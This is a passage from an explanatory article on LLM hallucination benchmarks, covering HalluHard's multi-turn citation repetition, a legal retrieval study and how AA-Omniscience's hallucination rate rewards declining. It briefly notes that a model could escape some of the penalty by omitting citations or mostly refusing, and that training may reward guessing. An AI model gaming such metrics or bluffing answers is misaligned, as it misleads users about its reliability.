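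### Earlier answers as context

From the second turn on, the prompt also contains the model's own earlier answers. If the first answer cites a paper that doesn't exist, that citation stays in the context, and nothing marks it as made up.

Fan and colleagues counted how often a wrong reference from the first turn came back later in conversations about research questions, with search off. The two versions of GPT-5.2 repeated the most:

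| Model | Wrong references in first turn | Repeated later | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 34 | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 152 | 19 | 12.5% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 223 | 21 | 9.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 433 | 16 | 3.7% |

If a model repeats a wrong reference from an earlier answer, the repetition is faithful to the conversation. A checker that compared the third answer with everything in the prompt would therefore find support for it in the first answer.

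Hallucination rates also rose from turn to turn on the legal, research and medical questions. Fan and colleagues attribute the rise to models building on their earlier mistakes. That must be part of the cause, but most models repeated fewer than one in ten of their wrong references, so exact repetition can't explain much of the rise. The follow-up questions may also have been harder, because they ask for more detail about whatever the model has just described, and citations most often fail on details.

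The hallucination rate on coding questions fell over the three turns. These conversations usually started with a request to build something and then narrowed to fixing one function, which gave the models fewer chances to invent packages. This fits the idea that the rate is affected by changes in the questions as well as by the growing conversation history.

### An earlier test of legal research products

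HalluHard's legal questions come largely from *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a study of commercial products that combine a language model with a database of legal documents. Some vendors had promised that retrieval would eliminate hallucinations or make citations "hallucination-free". The study compared Lexis+ AI (from LexisNexis), Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI (both from Thomson Reuters) with GPT-4, which answered without retrieval.

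Magesh and colleagues judged whether each answer was correct and, separately, how it used sources:

- **Grounded:** the answer's key claims cite relevant legal documents that support them.
- **Misgrounded:** the key claims have citations, but the cited documents don't support them.
- **Ungrounded:** the key claims have no citations.

An answer counted as a hallucination if it was incorrect or misgrounded. This included correct answers with misleading citations, because a lawyer who relied on such a citation could present a court with a case that doesn't support the argument. A correct answer with no citations counted as incomplete.

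The three products hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions. GPT-4 did worse than any of them, so retrieval probably helped, but the products fell far short of their advertising. This comparison is weaker evidence about retrieval than HalluHard's, because the products differ from plain GPT-4 in their prompts and other software as well as their databases. The products have also changed since the tests in 2024.

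The misgrounded category corresponds to HalluHard's content errors. HalluHard has no counterpart to the ungrounded category, because its extractor skips claims without citations. A model that stated doubtful claims without the required citations would therefore avoid some of the penalty.

### Obscure facts and invented ones

Search can help most when a model guesses at something it doesn't know. To find out when models guess, Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions and had models answer them from memory. Some were about obscure details of real things, such as the dimensions of "Surface 6", an artwork by Abir Karmakar, or the digital identifier of a paper with six citations. Others used the same templates for artworks and papers that don't exist.

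Models declined questions about invented things more often than questions about obscure real ones, for which they were more likely to make up an answer. Fan and colleagues suggest that a model can detect that an invented title is unfamiliar because it does not appear in the training data. An obscure artwork may appear there just enough for the model to treat the question as answerable, but too rarely for it to have learned the answer. A guess about a real artwork also has some chance of being right, so training may have rewarded guessing.

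If this explanation is correct, tests built on invented people and places make models look more cautious than they are. Search is also most likely to find something in the obscure real cases.

Reasoning had mixed effects here too. GPT-5.2 Thinking declined to answer significantly more often than GPT-5.2, especially on obscure facts, while DeepSeek's models showed the opposite trend. Together with Kirichenko and colleagues' results, this suggests that the effect of reasoning depends on how a developer trains the model.

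### What current models can recall

The models in HalluHard date from late 2025. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has a benchmark with more recent results on recall from memory. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. It measures how much a model knows and whether it declines to answer when it doesn't know.

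An updated version appeared in October 2026. It drops the questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it than on the original. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting answers the most questions correctly, 79%. Two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third at 8%.

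It would be surprising if a model that small were among the most reliable sources of facts, and the ranking doesn't show that it is. The explanation is the denominator. If a model gives $C$ correct, $I$ incorrect and $P$ partial answers and declines $D$ questions, its rate is

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{I}{I+P+D}.$$

The correct answers don't appear anywhere in the formula. The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. The benchmark's net score does include them, and subtracts the share of wrong answers from the share of right ones:

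$$\text{net score} = 100 \times \frac{C-I}{C+I+P+D}.$$

Fable 5.2's net score is 67 and its accuracy is 79%, so about 12% of its answers must be wrong. The remaining 9% are partial answers or refusals. Its hallucination rate is the share of the 21% not answered correctly that is wrong, which is 12 out of 21, or roughly 57%. That sounds alarming for a model that gets about one question in eight wrong. The table compares it with two invented models.

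| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or declined | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 12% |
| Invented model that always answers | 90 | 10 | 0 | 100% | 10% |
| Invented model that mostly declines | 10 | 7 | 83 | 8% | 7% |

The model that always answers gets the worst possible rate, although it has the most knowledge. The model that mostly declines gets an excellent rate, but 7 out of 17 of its answers are wrong. LFM3-1.7B may well behave like this second model.

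The low rates of the Gemini 4 models are more informative. If a model gives wrong answers to 4% of the questions it fails to answer correctly, then at most about 4% of all its answers can be wrong, a third of Fable 5.2's share. Neither Gemini model is among the top three by net score, which implies that they answered at most about two thirds of the questions correctly. On the rest, they almost always declined or gave a partial answer. A user who can look things up might prefer such a model to one that gives more correct answers but also more wrong ones.

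These figures can't be compared with HalluHard's. HalluHard calculates its rate over the claims a model makes, so refusals aren't counted, while here every refusal lowers the rate. The questions also differ, since HalluHard requires a source for each claim.

Fable 5.2 also may not have produced all the answers behind its score, because the leaderboard labels the entry "Default Fallback". DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes how Anthropic screened prompts about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or AI engineering for an earlier version, Claude Fable 5. Flagged prompts either went to a weaker model or got a refusal. If the label refers to the same arrangement, a weaker model may have answered some of the questions on science, health and software. Refusals would lower both Fable 5.2's accuracy and its hallucination rate, because Artificial Analysis includes unanswered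 questions in the denominator but doesn't count them as errors.
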